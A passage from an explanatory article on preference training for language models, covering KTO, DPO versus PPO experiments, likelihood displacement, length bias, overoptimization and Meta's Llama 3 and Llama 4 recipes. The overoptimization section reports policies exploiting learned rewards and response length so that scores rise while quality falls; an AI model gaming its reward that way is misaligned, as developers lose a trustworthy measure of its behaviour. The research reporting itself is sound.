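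These labels still came from comparisons, and a rejected response may be good. The researchers therefore also trained a model with KTO on only one response per prompt from OpenAssistant, a public dataset, which left KTO with 72% less data. The model's responses beat the dataset's own example responses 63% of the time, compared with 60% after DPO on the full pairs and 65% after KTO on all the responses. The margins of error were nearly 4 points, so the test shows that KTO can match DPO without pairs, but not that it is better. In another test, KTO still outperformed DPO after the researchers discarded 90% of the desirable responses and gave the remaining ones more weight.

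Developers can also use KTO with scalar ratings by treating every response above some threshold as desirable, although this discards the differences between responses on the same side of the threshold. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) applies KTO to language models that generate text by diffusion. Like a plain choice between two responses, a thumbs up doesn't record how much a response matters, so KTO does not solve the problem of the medical error and the two improvements in style. Users also decide when to press a thumbs button, while the researchers' datasets have a label for every response, so KTO's results on those datasets may not carry over to feedback from a deployed chatbot.

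## Controlled experiments on DPO and reward-model training

In theory, DPO and RLHF produce the same policy if developers have unlimited preference comparisons and a policy that can take any form. Real training meets neither condition, so researchers have trained copies of one model with each method and compared the results. They have also measured side effects that the theory doesn't rule out, such as responses that keep getting longer. Most experiments comparing the two methods date from 2023 and 2024 and use PPO as the reinforcement learning algorithm.

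### The original DPO experiments

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues first tested DPO on a task with a known reward. The model had to continue the opening of a film review in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier, which estimates how positive a text is, replaced human raters. In each pair of continuations, the one it scored as more positive became the chosen response.

"Direct Preference Optimization: Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model" reports 22 training runs with GPT-2 Large, which varied the method and how strongly it held the policy near the reference model. Average reward and KL divergence from the reference model were measured every 100 steps, since a policy can often gain reward just by moving further from that model. DPO had the highest reward at every KL divergence. It even beat a version of PPO that trained on the true rewards, which came from a sentiment classifier,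 so errors in a learned reward model can't explain the gap, and PPO was worse at maximizing the objective that both methods share.

The second task, summarizing Reddit posts, used human preferences. DPO and PPO started from the same SFT version of GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, and GPT-4 compared their summaries with human-written ones. DPO won about 61% of these comparisons and PPO 57%, each at its best temperature. At high temperatures, PPO's win rate could fall to that of the original GPT-J, while DPO's fell much less.

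In a direct comparison, people preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. GPT-4 preferred them 54% of the time when prompted to judge both conciseness and coverage of the important points, but only 47% of the time when prompted to judge coverage alone. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues used the first prompt for their main results because it produced judgments closer to people's. With that prompt, GPT-4 agreed with people 67% of the time, and people agreed with each other 65% of the time.

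Both models then summarized news articles, which neither had seen in preference training. DPO kept its lead, beating the reference summaries 36% of the time, compared with 26% for PPO.

The third task, dialogue, was closest to a chatbot's work, but it had no working PPO baseline. The researchers tried a public PPO model but found no prompt or temperature at which it beat Pythia 2.8B, a base model with no fine-tuning. Instead, they compared DPO with sampling 128 responses from a fine-tuned model and keeping the one that a reward model scored highest. DPO did about as well or better, with far less computation per answer. The paper's evidence that DPO beats PPO therefore comes from film reviews and summaries, with models of at most 6 billion parameters and GPT-4 as the main judge.

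### Later comparisons with PPO

A poorly tuned PPO run can make DPO look better than it is. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) showed the effect of tuning PPO on Code Llama 34B, a programming model. Before reinforcement learning, the model solved 38.6% of the introductory problems in the APPS benchmark, given five attempts at each. A basic PPO run reduced this to 18.0%. Rescaling the advantages brought it back to 38.1%, larger batches raised it to 42.3%, and letting the reference model slowly follow the policy raised it to 44.4%.

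With these changes, PPO beat DPO on every task Xu and colleagues tried. On Anthropic's dialogue data, with Llama 2 7B as the starting model, GPT-4 rated PPO's response better in 42% of cases and DPO's better in 30%, with the rest tied. The gap was wider in programming. The table also includes iterative DPO, which repeatedly generates responses, labels them and trains on the new pairs. CodeContests is a harder set of competition problems.

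| Code Llama 34B after | APPS, introductory | APPS, competition | CodeContests |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 38.6% | 3.9% | 15.2% |
| DPO | – | – | 0.0% |
| Iterative DPO | 34.2% | 3.7% | 3.2% |
| PPO | 44.4% | 9.1% | 22.4% |

After DPO on CodeContests, the model often wrote meaningless fragments of code. But PPO's advantage over SFT alone depended on model size. With the 7-billion-parameter Code Llama, PPO solved 29.4% of the introductory problems and SFT alone solved 30.0%. Automatic tests determined which programs were correct in both training and evaluation, so these results concern a task with an exact reward. Open-ended questions from chatbot users, such as how to care for a sourdough starter, have no comparable reward.

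In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) separated the effects of the algorithm, the data and the reward model. They started every run from Tülu 2 13B, an open SFT model that averaged 56.8 across the 11 benchmarks they used. To compare algorithms, they trained one model with DPO and another with PPO on each of five datasets, using a reward model trained on the same pairs for PPO.

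| What changed | Average score |
|---|---|
| Dataset, from the worst of 14 to the best, all with DPO | 51.5 to 61.0 |
| Algorithm, from DPO to PPO, averaged over five datasets | 0.7 points higher |
| Reward model, from 13 to 70 billion parameters | 62.2 to 62.8 |
| Extra mathematics and programming prompts for PPO, with the larger reward model | 62.8 to 62.4 |

PPO outscored DPO on all five datasets, by 0.1 to 1.2 points, but the choice of data affected scores far more. PPO's gains were in programming (2.9 points), safety (2.3) and reasoning (1.3), while it scored 2.5 points lower than DPO on truthfulness. Models trained with PPO were much more likely to work through mathematics problems step by step, which may explain some of the gain in reasoning.

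Better reward models improved the policies trained with them surprisingly little. Using a larger reward model raised the policy's accuracy on school mathematics from 53% to 58% and left most other scores about the same. Training the smaller reward model on a wider mix of data raised its RewardBench score from 61.0 to 79.8, but the average score of the policy trained with it fell slightly, from 62.2 to 61.6. A reward model's accuracy on test pairs is therefore a weak guide to how well the resulting policy will perform.

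The best dataset was UltraFeedback, which has AI-generated labels. DPO on a 2023 dataset of votes by Chatbot Arena volunteers raised the instruction-following score from 44.2 to 50.8 but lowered the safety score from 91.8 to 67.3. PPO on the same votes lowered safety less, to 79.4, and DPO on a larger Arena dataset from 2024 lowered it to 58.1. Ivison and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the volunteers tend to prefer more toxic responses. The prompts may also contribute, since they come from people who visit the site to test chatbots.

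*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) lists several reinforcement learning algorithms, including GRPO, that need less memory than PPO because they don't use a value model. They remove part of DPO's advantage in memory use. Later research has also examined when each method performs better, instead of looking for a single winner. Shi and colleagues, for example, found that the answer depends on whether the policy or the reward model is the main limitation.

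### Why chosen responses become less likely

The DPO loss can fall while the chosen response loses probability, as long as the rejected response loses more. Several groups, including Pal and colleagues, reported in 2024 that this often happens. In *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024), Razin, Malladi and colleagues named this effect likelihood displacement and studied where the lost probability goes.

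Earlier explanations for why DPO can lower the probability of preferred responses had pointed to the number of training examples, the length of the responses or the SFT stage. Razin and colleagues therefore trained on a single prompt, which asked the model to agree or disagree with a statement, and used one-token responses. When they trained Llama 3 8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but the tokens that became more likely included harmless variants such as "yes". When they trained the smaller OLMo 1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and the opposite answer, "Yes", was among the tokens whose probability rose most. The effect also appeared without SFT, and with IPO in place of DPO.

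This happens because of how a language model scores tokens. The network turns the text so far into a list of numbers, called the hidden vector, and stores another vector for each token. A token's score is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of these two vectors, and a higher score means a higher probability. To favor "No" over "Never", training moves the hidden vector in the direction of the "No" vector minus the "Never" vector.

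Suppose the vectors have only two entries: (−2, 0) for "No", (−3, 1) for "Never" and (2, 0) for "Yes". The direction is then (1, −1). "Never" is the more extreme negative, so a move away from it is also a move toward "Yes". Half a step in this direction has the following effect:

| Token | Probability before | Change in score | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 60% | −1 | 41% |
| Never | 30% | −2 | 8% |
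| Yes | 10% | +1 | 51% |

"No" was twice as likely as "Never" and is now more than five times as likely, so the DPO loss has fallen. But the most likely answer is now "Yes". In real training the token vectors also change, and there are thousands of entries, but Razin and colleagues proved that the same quantities determine what happens. The more similar the chosen and rejected tokens' vectors are, the more probability the chosen token tends to lose.

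For longer responses, the hidden vectors matter as well. Let *H*_c be the sum of the hidden vectors from which the model predicts each token of the chosen response, and *H*_r the same sum for the rejected one. Razin and colleagues measure similarity with the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

$$\text{CHES} = H_c \cdot H_r - \lVert H_c\rVert^2$$

They computed this score for every pair in UltraFeedback and trained models on groups of 512 pairs with similar scores. The chosen responses gained probability in the groups with low scores and lost more probability as the scores rose. Pal and colleagues had suggested counting the edits that separate the two responses, but this count didn't predict the losses.

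The effect made models less safe when Razin and colleagues used DPO to train them to refuse unsafe requests. They sampled two responses to each request and used an AI judge to identify refusals. They always preferred a refusal to a response that complied, and used a reward model to choose between two responses of the same type. The models were already fairly safe, so both responses were refusals for over 70% of the requests. After DPO, Llama 3 8B Instruct refused only 33.4% of the training requests, down from 74.4%, and Gemma 2B fell from 80.5% to 54.8%.

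One remedy is to add an SFT term, −λ log π(*y*_c|*x*), which raises the loss whenever the chosen response becomes less likely. The two sets of changes to the sourdough pair both gave a DPO loss of 0.220. With the SFT term added and λ at 0.01, the total loss is 0.780 if the chosen answer's log-probability rises from −60 to −56, and 0.870 if it falls to −65. SLiC-HF, a method from the same period as DPO, included a similar term. In the refusal experiment, the SFT term prevented the decline, but filtering the data worked better. Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, and refusal rates rose more than they did with the SFT term. Filtering failed once they kept more than about 15% of the pairs, so this remedy discards most of the data.

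A falling probability isn't always a problem. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, point out that developers often fine-tune the reference model on the chosen responses before DPO. Those responses are then roughly what the reference model would write, and their average log-ratio is approximately

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]=-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$$

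This can't be positive, and it falls whenever the policy moves away from the reference model, whether or not the policy improves. In their experiments, win rates rose at first as the chosen responses became less likely, and fell only later. Whether the policy improves depends on which responses gain the probability, and the loss doesn't show that.

### Longer responses

People often prefer longer answers, and DPO exaggerates this preference. In Anthropic's dialogue data, the chosen responses average 79.6 tokens and the rejected ones 75.7, a difference of 5%. In the Reddit summaries, the difference is 8%. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia 2.8B on both datasets, and the DPO models' responses were about twice as long on average. Many were longer than almost anything in the training data. Lower values of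 β produced longer responses.

To find the cause, Park and colleagues measured how the implicit reward varied with response length. Length explained 30% to 46% of the reward's variation on the policy's own responses, but had little or no correlation with it on responses from the dataset. A developer would therefore see hardly any sign of the bias in the data they would normally check. Reward models in RLHF have a similar weakness when they score text unlike their training data.

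Park and colleagues' remedy subtracts α times the number of tokens from the reward. The derivation of DPO then goes through as before and gives

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,\ell_\pi(y_c)-\beta\,\ell_\pi(y_r)+\alpha|y_c|-\alpha|y_r|\big)$$

With α at 0.01, if the chosen response is 40 tokens longer than the rejected one, the value inside the brackets starts at 0.4 instead of zero, and the pair's first update has a weight of 0.40 instead of 0.50. If the chosen response is 40 tokens shorter, the weight is 0.60. The model therefore learns more from pairs in which the shorter response won.

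At the same average length, the corrected models had win rates nearly 20% higher than ordinary DPO models on dialogue and about 15% higher on summaries. At the same β, the win rates barely differed, even though the corrected models wrote less and the judge, GPT-4, tends to favor long answers. The judge's bias may also explain why DPO often seems to peak early. In the dialogue runs, ordinary DPO reached its highest win rate within the first 10% of the data, when its responses had nearly doubled in length. The corrected model improved steadily for two full passes through the data and finished ahead.

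Park and colleagues used only one model size and two fairly small datasets. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) presents a later method, based on the argument that the DPO loss is itself sensitive to length, apart from any bias in the data. The method shortened outputs by 10–40% while improving performance, especially in reasoning.

### Decline with further training

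In RLHF, too much training against a reward model can make responses worse while their scores from that model keep rising. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. To avoid the expense of human judges, they used a fixed "gold" reward model to label the training data for a second reward model. They then trained policies against the second model and tracked the gold model's scores for the policies' responses.

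DPO has no separate reward model for the policy to exploit, so it wasn't obvious that overoptimization would occur there too. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. They used DPO, IPO and SLiC, with seven settings of β for each. SLiC's loss stops widening the margin between preferred and rejected summaries once it reaches a fixed value. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

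As the policies moved away from the reference model, win rates rose and then fell under all three methods. A formula from the RLHF experiments fitted the curve well. If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, and *a* and *b* are constants estimated from the data, the formula is

$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

which peaks at *d* = *e*^(*a*/*b* − 1). An ordinary quadratic in *d* fitted about equally well, so the results support the rise and fall more than this particular formula.

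When β was low, most runs did best within the first quarter of the data and then got worse. The smallest model drifted furthest and declined almost at once. The largest model was more robust and showed little or no decline with IPO, which is consistent with Azar and colleagues' argument about IPO's fixed target. Correcting for length didn't prevent the decline, so the policies must have been exploiting other features as well.

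Among models of the same size, neither the training loss nor the accuracy of the implicit reward had a clear relationship with the win rate. To know when to stop training, a developer therefore has to generate responses during training and have a person or another model judge them.

### Comparisons of the model's own responses

Plain DPO trains a model on a fixed set of responses, which a different model may have written. Xu and colleagues tested the effect of this mismatch with about 30,000 expert comparisons from SafeRLHF, which labels helpfulness and safety separately. They started with a Llama 2 7B model fine-tuned on unrelated instructions. Other AI models scored helpfulness, relative to a model that the dataset's creators released, and safety.

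| Training | Safe responses | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| DPO | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| SFT on the dataset's safe responses, then DPO | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| The same, without pairs of two unsafe responses | 80.8% | 2.46 |
| The same, also without pairs of two safe responses | 95.8% | −2.86 |
| Iterative DPO, first round | 86.7% | −3.22 |
| Iterative DPO, fourth round | 99.9% | −2.96 |
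| SFT on the safe responses, then PPO | 99.6% | 4.47 |

Making the reference model more like the dataset helped DPO, and so did removing pairs of two unsafe responses. The latter fits Razin and colleagues' finding that pairs whose responses are of the same type do the most harm. Iterative DPO, which trained on new on-policy responses labeled by a reward model, became as safe as PPO but remained much less helpful.

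Xu and colleagues also built a small example with eight prompts and eight possible responses. DPO raised the probability of one response from 0.11 to 0.23, even though that response appeared in no comparison. PPO did not raise it, because its KL penalty also applies to responses that are missing from the comparisons.

Tang and colleagues (2024) used a single loss, IPO, to compare training on a fixed dataset with several ways of updating or reordering the data as the policy changed. Later researchers cite their work as clear evidence for online training. Online DPO applies the same principle by training on new pairs from the current policy.

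Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, measured how many choices online training could save. Their team at Google DeepMind used a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters and 200,000 training prompts. They compared four versions of RLHF:

- **Offline:** collect all the choices on responses from the starting model, fit a reward model, then train the policy.
- **Periodic:** after every 25,600 choices, retrain both models from the start, then collect the next choices on the new policy's responses.
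- **Online:** update both models after every 64 choices.
- **Information-directed:** do the same, but choose which responses to compare.

In the last version, the policy writes 16 responses to each prompt, and 100 small networks attached to the reward model predict the outcome of every possible comparison. The software picks the pair on which their predictions vary most. For a prompt to classify a comment about drinking water as positive or negative, the least informative pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral." The reward model would learn almost nothing from a choice between the first two, and according to Razin and colleagues, such similar pairs are also the most likely to cause displacement in DPO.

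The information-directed version needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match offline RLHF with 200,000. The paper's headline figure, a 1,000-fold reduction in choices, is extrapolated from fitted curves. It compares one million choices for the new method with one billion for offline RLHF.

All four versions used a reward model, so the savings came from when the researchers collected choices and what they collected them on, not from replacing DPO. Asghari and colleagues also tried updating the policy online without a reward model. Their best attempt did somewhat better than offline RLHF but fell well short of online RLHF, probably because the reward model in the online version also ranked responses that nobody had compared and scored responses to another 64 prompts that had no choices.

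During online training, performance collapsed after a while. The update pushed each response up or down by its predicted chance of winning minus one half. For a pair with predicted chances of 70% and 30%, the pushes were 0.2 and −0.2, which cancel. Adding a small positive number to both prevented the collapse. This gives the pair a net upward push, much as the SFT term pushes up the chosen response in DPO.

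All the choices were simulated. A larger reward model, based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback, scored each response, and the software drew a winner at random with Bradley–Terry probabilities. The same simulator also judged the finished policies. The simulation included no careless clicks or circular preferences, and it used one consistent set of preferences throughout. The tenfold saving therefore shows what is possible when choices exactly follow the Bradley–Terry model's assumptions. It is unknown how much of the saving would remain with real users.

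### Who made the choices and who judged the results

Other experiments also replaced people at one stage or both:

| Experiment | Source of the training choices | Judge of the results |
|---|---|---|
| Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, film reviews | Sentiment classifier | The same classifier |
| Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, summaries | People | Mostly GPT-4 |
| Xu and colleagues, programming | Automatic tests | Automatic tests |
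| Ivison and colleagues, best dataset | AI model | Benchmarks, some with an AI judge |
| Park and colleagues | People | GPT-4 |
| Asghari and colleagues | Simulator | The same simulator |

Artificial labels are suitable for comparing algorithms because researchers know the true reward and can repeat a run many times. But experiments with these labels can't show whether a chatbot's users would notice a difference between the algorithms. Even when people chose between responses, they were generally annotators judging answers to someone else's request. An AI judge's biases also affect the results, and changing its instructions was enough to reverse the ranking of DPO and PPO on summaries.

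In *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows*, Borovkov, Rykov and colleagues (2026) used feedback from customer-support operators doing their own jobs. Their model suggests the operator's next step, such as sending a message, clicking a button or closing the chat. The operator either accepts the suggestion or does something else. The researchers turned each override into a pair, with the operator's action as the chosen response and the model's suggestion as the rejected one.

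DPO training on these pairs lowered the model's accuracy in predicting the operator's actual action from 76.03% to 69.97%. A related method, Anchored Preference Optimization, lowered it to 68.73%. Borovkov and colleagues suggest three causes. The pairs came only from cases where the operator had stepped in, which are harder than usual. Some kinds of action appeared far more often as corrections than others, so the model could lower its loss by favoring those actions everywhere. And many of the rejected suggestions weren't real errors. After a review, they estimated that 37.2% had been acceptable, and that the operator may have softened the wording or made an optional check first.

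The operators' corrections did contain useful information. When Borovkov and colleagues added 40,000 of them to ordinary SFT data, accuracy on previously rejected cases rose from 14.88% to 25.72%, and accuracy on normal cases hardly changed. They also trained a separate model on the record of accepted and rejected suggestions to decide when the system could act alone. In production, the full system handled 45% of sessions without an operator and cut operators' active time by 39%, with no significant change in quality.

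The operators never saw two suggestions side by side, so this wasn't a test of DPO on chatbot comparisons in the usual sense. The accuracy measure also counts most valid alternatives as mistakes, and no RLHF run was done for comparison. Borovkov and colleagues recommend that future feedback replace the plain accept or reject with labels such as "acceptable with minor edits", so that differences in taste aren't recorded as errors in the training data.

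## How Meta trained Llama 3 on comparisons, and how DPO is used since

Llama 3 is one of the largest models known to have been through DPO, and Meta described its training in unusual detail. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), by Meta's Llama team, covers models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. (Meta released them in July 2024 as Llama 3.1, but the paper calls them Llama 3.) After pre-training, Meta improved the models in six rounds. One round went as follows:

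1. Annotators compared responses from the current models.
2. Meta trained a reward model on all the comparisons collected so far.
3. A chat model from the previous round wrote 10 to 30 responses to each prompt, and the reward model picked the best.
4. Meta used these picks, along with other examples, for SFT.
5. Meta trained the resulting model with DPO on the newest comparisons.
6. The best models then wrote the responses for the next round of comparisons.

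Annotators, not people using Meta's chatbot, wrote the messages and made the choices for the comparisons, though the paper calls each message to the model a "user prompt". In the model card for the first Llama 3 models, from April 2024, Meta states that neither the pre-training data nor the fine-tuning data included any Meta user data.

DPO replaced only the reinforcement learning step. Meta still needed a reward model for steps 2 and 3.

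### How the annotators compared responses

Each annotator held a conversation in which two different models answered every message. The models could differ in their training data or methods, which made the responses more varied. For programming, Meta took a copy of the partly trained model, continued its pre-training on a trillion tokens, more than 85% of them code, and used this "code expert" when collecting annotations. It made a similar expert for languages other than English.

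The annotator picked one response and graded the preference as "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "marginally better". There was no grade for a tie. Meta also encouraged annotators to improve the response they had picked, either by editing it or by telling the model what to change. For example, an annotator might pick one of two answers about sourdough, grade it "better", and add how much flour to use. The record would then contain three responses, ranked from best to worst: the edited one, the one originally picked and the rejected one.

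Meta split each conversation into one example per turn. The comparisons break down like this:

| Type of conversation | Share of comparisons | Average turns | Average tokens per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| General English | 81.99% | 4.1 | 271 |
| Programming | 6.93% | 3.2 | 463 |
| Reasoning and tools | 5.89% | 1.6 | 130 |
| Other languages | 5.19% | 1.8 | 421 |
| All | 100% | 3.8 | 284 |

These figures are shares and averages, and Meta doesn't give the number of comparisons. In the model card for the April models, Meta mentions over 10 million human-annotated examples but doesn't say how many were comparisons.

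The SFT data had a different balance, with general English making up only 53%, reasoning and tools 21%, and programming 15%. Meta relied less on comparisons for programming because software can check a program directly. Meta generated more than 2.7 million synthetic programming examples and ran the code in about a million of them through automatic checks and tests. About 20% of the solutions failed at first but passed after the model revised them.

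Meta changed the procedure for conversations in which the model used tools, such as a search engine. Annotators compared single messages instead of complete answers, because the model may send several messages before it finishes answering. If both messages had major problems, the annotator could edit one instead of choosing between them.

Annotators also wrote standing instructions for the model and checked whether it followed them throughout a conversation. In one example, the model had to plan meals for a family of two adults, three teenagers and two preschoolers, two or three days at a time, and ask for approval before writing a shopping list.

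Meta reviewed the annotators' work and gave them feedback. As the model improved, Meta asked them for more complex prompts in the areas where it was still weak. The comparisons therefore reflect Meta's priorities as well as the annotators' tastes. For example, a member of the public asking for help with dinner would have had no reason to test whether the chatbot still followed its instructions five messages later.

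### What Meta used the reward model for

Before training, Meta discarded every pair that the annotator had graded "slightly better" or "marginally better", and it treated the two stronger grades equally. The reward model's loss for Llama 2 had included a margin that depended on the grade, much like the margin loss in the HelpSteer2 experiments. Meta removed the margin for Llama 3 because it helped less as the dataset grew.

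Meta built Llama 3's reward model from the pre-trained model, whereas OpenAI had built InstructGPT's from the SFT model. Meta put each prompt and its two or three responses into a single sequence, with the responses in random order, instead of running the network once for each response. Meta reports that this was more efficient and no less accurate.

Meta used the reward model mainly for rejection sampling. For each prompt from the annotation work, the best available chat model generated between 10 and 30 responses, and the one with the highest reward score became an SFT example. With 10 samples, the chance that at least one scores in the top 10% of the chat model's possible responses is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. With 30 samples it is 96%. SFT on the selected responses makes similar ones more common, so the policy moves toward higher rewards without reinforcement learning. The policy also picks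 up the reward model's mistakes, because a response with an undeserved high score is just as likely to be selected.

In later rounds, Meta added instructions about tone, style and format to the prompts during sampling. It skipped rejection sampling for tool use because it had seen no improvement on its tests.

Meta also used the reward model to filter training data. It kept an example if the reward model's score was in the top quarter, or if a Llama 3 model asked to grade the example gave it full marks. The two methods often disagreed, and Meta accepted examples that passed either one because the combination found the most good examples in an internal check. The disagreement suggests that a model trained on people's choices and a model asked to grade examples measure different things, which matters for developers who replace human comparisons with an AI judge's.

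Early rounds produced too many emojis, exclamation points and apologies, so Meta wrote rules to remove them or limit how often they appeared.

### The DPO stage

Meta trained the reward model on comparisons from every round, but used mainly the latest batches for DPO. The responses in those batches came from the best models of the previous round, so they were closer to what the policy itself would write. Older comparisons can still help a reward model predict what people like, but DPO would use them to change the probabilities of responses that the policy has mostly stopped producing.

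Meta set β to 0.1, the default used by Rafailov and colleagues, and the learning rate to 10⁻⁵, the rate it had used for SFT of its largest models. It also made two changes to the loss.

Chat models use special formatting tokens to mark who is speaking and where a message ends. Meta left these out of the DPO loss because including them could make the model repeat itself at the end of a response or stop abruptly. Meta hypothesizes that this happens because the same tokens appear in both the preferred and the rejected response, so the loss pushes their probability up and down at once.

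DPO's gradient helps explain this. If two responses begin with the same tokens, the gradient terms for those tokens cancel exactly. The end marker follows different text in each response, so its terms don't cancel. Training makes the model more likely to stop after the chosen text and less likely to stop after the rejected text. If the first effect spreads to other responses, the model stops too early, and if the second does, it continues past where it should stop.

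**Adding a likelihood term.** The second change was an extra term that rewards the model for keeping the chosen response probable:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,\ell_\pi(y_c)-\beta\,\ell_\pi(y_r)\big)-0.2\,\log\pi(y_c\mid x)$$

Meta says it uses the term to preserve the format of the responses and to prevent the chosen response's probability from falling, as it can under plain DPO. Razin and colleagues tested the same kind of SFT term.

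Meta gives the last term's coefficient, 0.2, but doesn't say whether it summed the term over the response's tokens or averaged it, which makes a large difference. At the start of training, DPO pushes up the chosen response's log-probability with a strength of 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. A summed term would add 0.2, four times as much, and the training would resemble SFT with some DPO added. An averaged term would add only about 0.0007 for a response of 284 tokens, roughly a seventieth of DPO's push.

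The finished models can handle up to 128,000 tokens of text at once, but Meta used only short examples for DPO. This did not harm performance on long texts, as long as the SFT model was already good at them. Meta suspects that DPO involved too few training steps to undo what the model had learned.

At each stage (reward modeling, SFT and DPO), Meta trained several models with different data or settings and averaged their parameters. The paper describes SFT as starting from the pre-trained model, which implies that each round reused the comparisons and sampled responses from the previous round, but not its parameters.

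### Why Meta chose DPO over PPO

Meta also tried PPO, but reports that DPO needed less computation for large models and performed better, especially on instruction-following tests such as IFEval. Meta published no scores for the PPO models, no settings and no measurements of computing time, so nobody outside the company can check how well it had tuned PPO.

Xu and colleagues and Ivison and colleagues both found that well-tuned PPO outperformed DPO, but neither group worked with anything close to 405 billion parameters. At that size, the policy and reference model together have 810 billion parameters, PPO also needs a value model and a reward model, and every failed attempt at tuning uses a lot of compute. DPO may have been the better choice for Meta even if a perfectly tuned PPO would have produced a slightly better model.

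Meta also used DPO in a form that had some of PPO's advantages. The policy generated new responses, a reward model scored them, and annotators compared fresh responses in each of six rounds, though all of this happened between training runs instead of during them. Llama 3's success is therefore weak evidence of how well DPO would work on one fixed set of comparisons with no reward model.

Meta dropped reinforcement learning only for the July Llama 3 models. When it launched the first two Llama 3 models in April, Meta (2024) listed SFT, rejection sampling, PPO and DPO as its methods. Interconnects' *Llama 3*, a newsletter article from the time of the April launch, points out that DPO was the only addition to Llama 2's methods and that most of the improvement came from cleaner data.

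Meta credited PPO and DPO with large gains in reasoning and programming. Even when a model often answers a reasoning question incorrectly, some of its attempts may contain a correct solution, and training on comparisons makes it produce such solutions more often. For its own evaluation, Meta had annotators compare the 70-billion-parameter model with its competitors on 1,800 prompts in 12 categories, such as asking for advice and summarizing. It withheld these prompts from the teams that built the models to prevent them from tuning the models to the test.

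### Llama 2's million comparisons

Meta disclosed more about quantities for Llama 2 than for Llama 3. *Llama 2* (2023) reports over a million comparisons, collected in 14 weekly batches, or more than 70,000 a week on average. Later batches were larger because Meta took on more annotators and they became faster with practice. Annotators made these comparisons, as they did for Llama 3.

The training was closer to classic RLHF. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) describes several rounds of rejection sampling followed by PPO, with one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety.

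As Llama 2 improved over successive batches of comparisons, the share of pairs that annotators graded "negligibly better or unsure" rose dramatically, while the share graded "significantly better" fell. Meta attributed this to the newer models often giving two equally good responses. If a developer keeps only the clear preferences, as Meta later did for Llama 3, each usable comparison costs more because annotators have to judge more pairs to find one. For Llama 3, Meta also drew the two responses from different models and wrote harder prompts, both of which should make clear differences more common.

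### DPO after Llama 3

DPO was already spreading before Llama 3. Lambert traces its popularity to Zephyr-β, an open model from October 2023, and also lists Tülu 2 and NVIDIA's Nemotron 4 340B among the models that used it or a variant. He considers its greatest effect to be that it made experiments with preference training cheaper and easier. Since then, developers have changed both where DPO comes in training and who or what makes the comparisons:

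| Model | Order of stages | How the DPO pairs got their labels |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (July 2024) | SFT, DPO, repeated in six rounds | Annotators chose |
| Tülu 3 (November 2024) | SFT, DPO, reinforcement learning | An AI model rated the responses |
| Llama 4 (April 2025) | Light SFT, reinforcement learning, light DPO | Not stated |
| Olmo 3 (December 2025) | SFT, DPO, reinforcement learning | The larger model's response counted as better |
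| LLM-jp-4 (2026) | SFT, DPO | An AI model rated the responses |

The reinforcement learning in Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 uses verifiable rewards instead of a reward model trained on comparisons. These rewards come from checking, for instance, whether the answer to a mathematics problem is correct. Before that stage, DPO trains the models for qualities that software can't check so easily.

According to Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), the company almost reversed Llama 3's approach, bringing back reinforcement learning as a main stage and using a small amount of DPO at the end to handle "corner cases" in response quality. Meta had found that too much SFT and DPO beforehand could limit what the model tried during reinforcement learning, which made it less accurate in reasoning, programming and mathematics.

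This is plausible because reinforcement learning can only reinforce responses that the policy samples. If a model gives the same wrong answer in all of 16 attempts at a problem, every attempt gets the same reward, so training has no basis for favoring one over another. SFT and DPO can make this more common by concentrating probability on fewer kinds of response. Problems that the model always solves also give every attempt the same reward. Meta therefore removed more than half of the SFT data, which Llama models had labeled as easy, and kept filtering the prompts during reinforcement learning so that only medium and hard ones remained. For Behemoth, the largest Llama 4 model, it removed 95% of the SFT data.

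The announcement contains no experiment that tests this order of stages against another. It also gives no number of DPO pairs.

Meta trained Llama 4 partly on data from its users, which it had not done with the first Llama 3 models. The data included people's conversations with the Meta AI chatbot and public posts from Facebook and Instagram, according to the *Meta Transparency Report*, which Stanford's research center CRFM compiled from the company's disclosures. Meta lists both as pre-training sources, so they are not evidence that it trained Llama 4 on users' choices between two responses. The researchers gave Meta no credit for disclosing who produced its new human data, what instructions those people received, or how much it paid them.

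Meta may no longer use the recipe it used for Llama 4. The developer site that hosts Meta's *Llama 4* page also lists newer models, including Muse Spark 1.2 and Muse Glimmer.

### Pairs made by machines

Most of the popular datasets for DPO no longer contain human choices. Lambert describes two ways of making pairs without them.

Tülu 3 expanded UltraFeedback's method, in which several models answer a prompt and a strong AI model rates the answers. It included answers from the model being trained. Work from that period suggested that this was important, because DPO then adjusts the probabilities of text the model actually produces.

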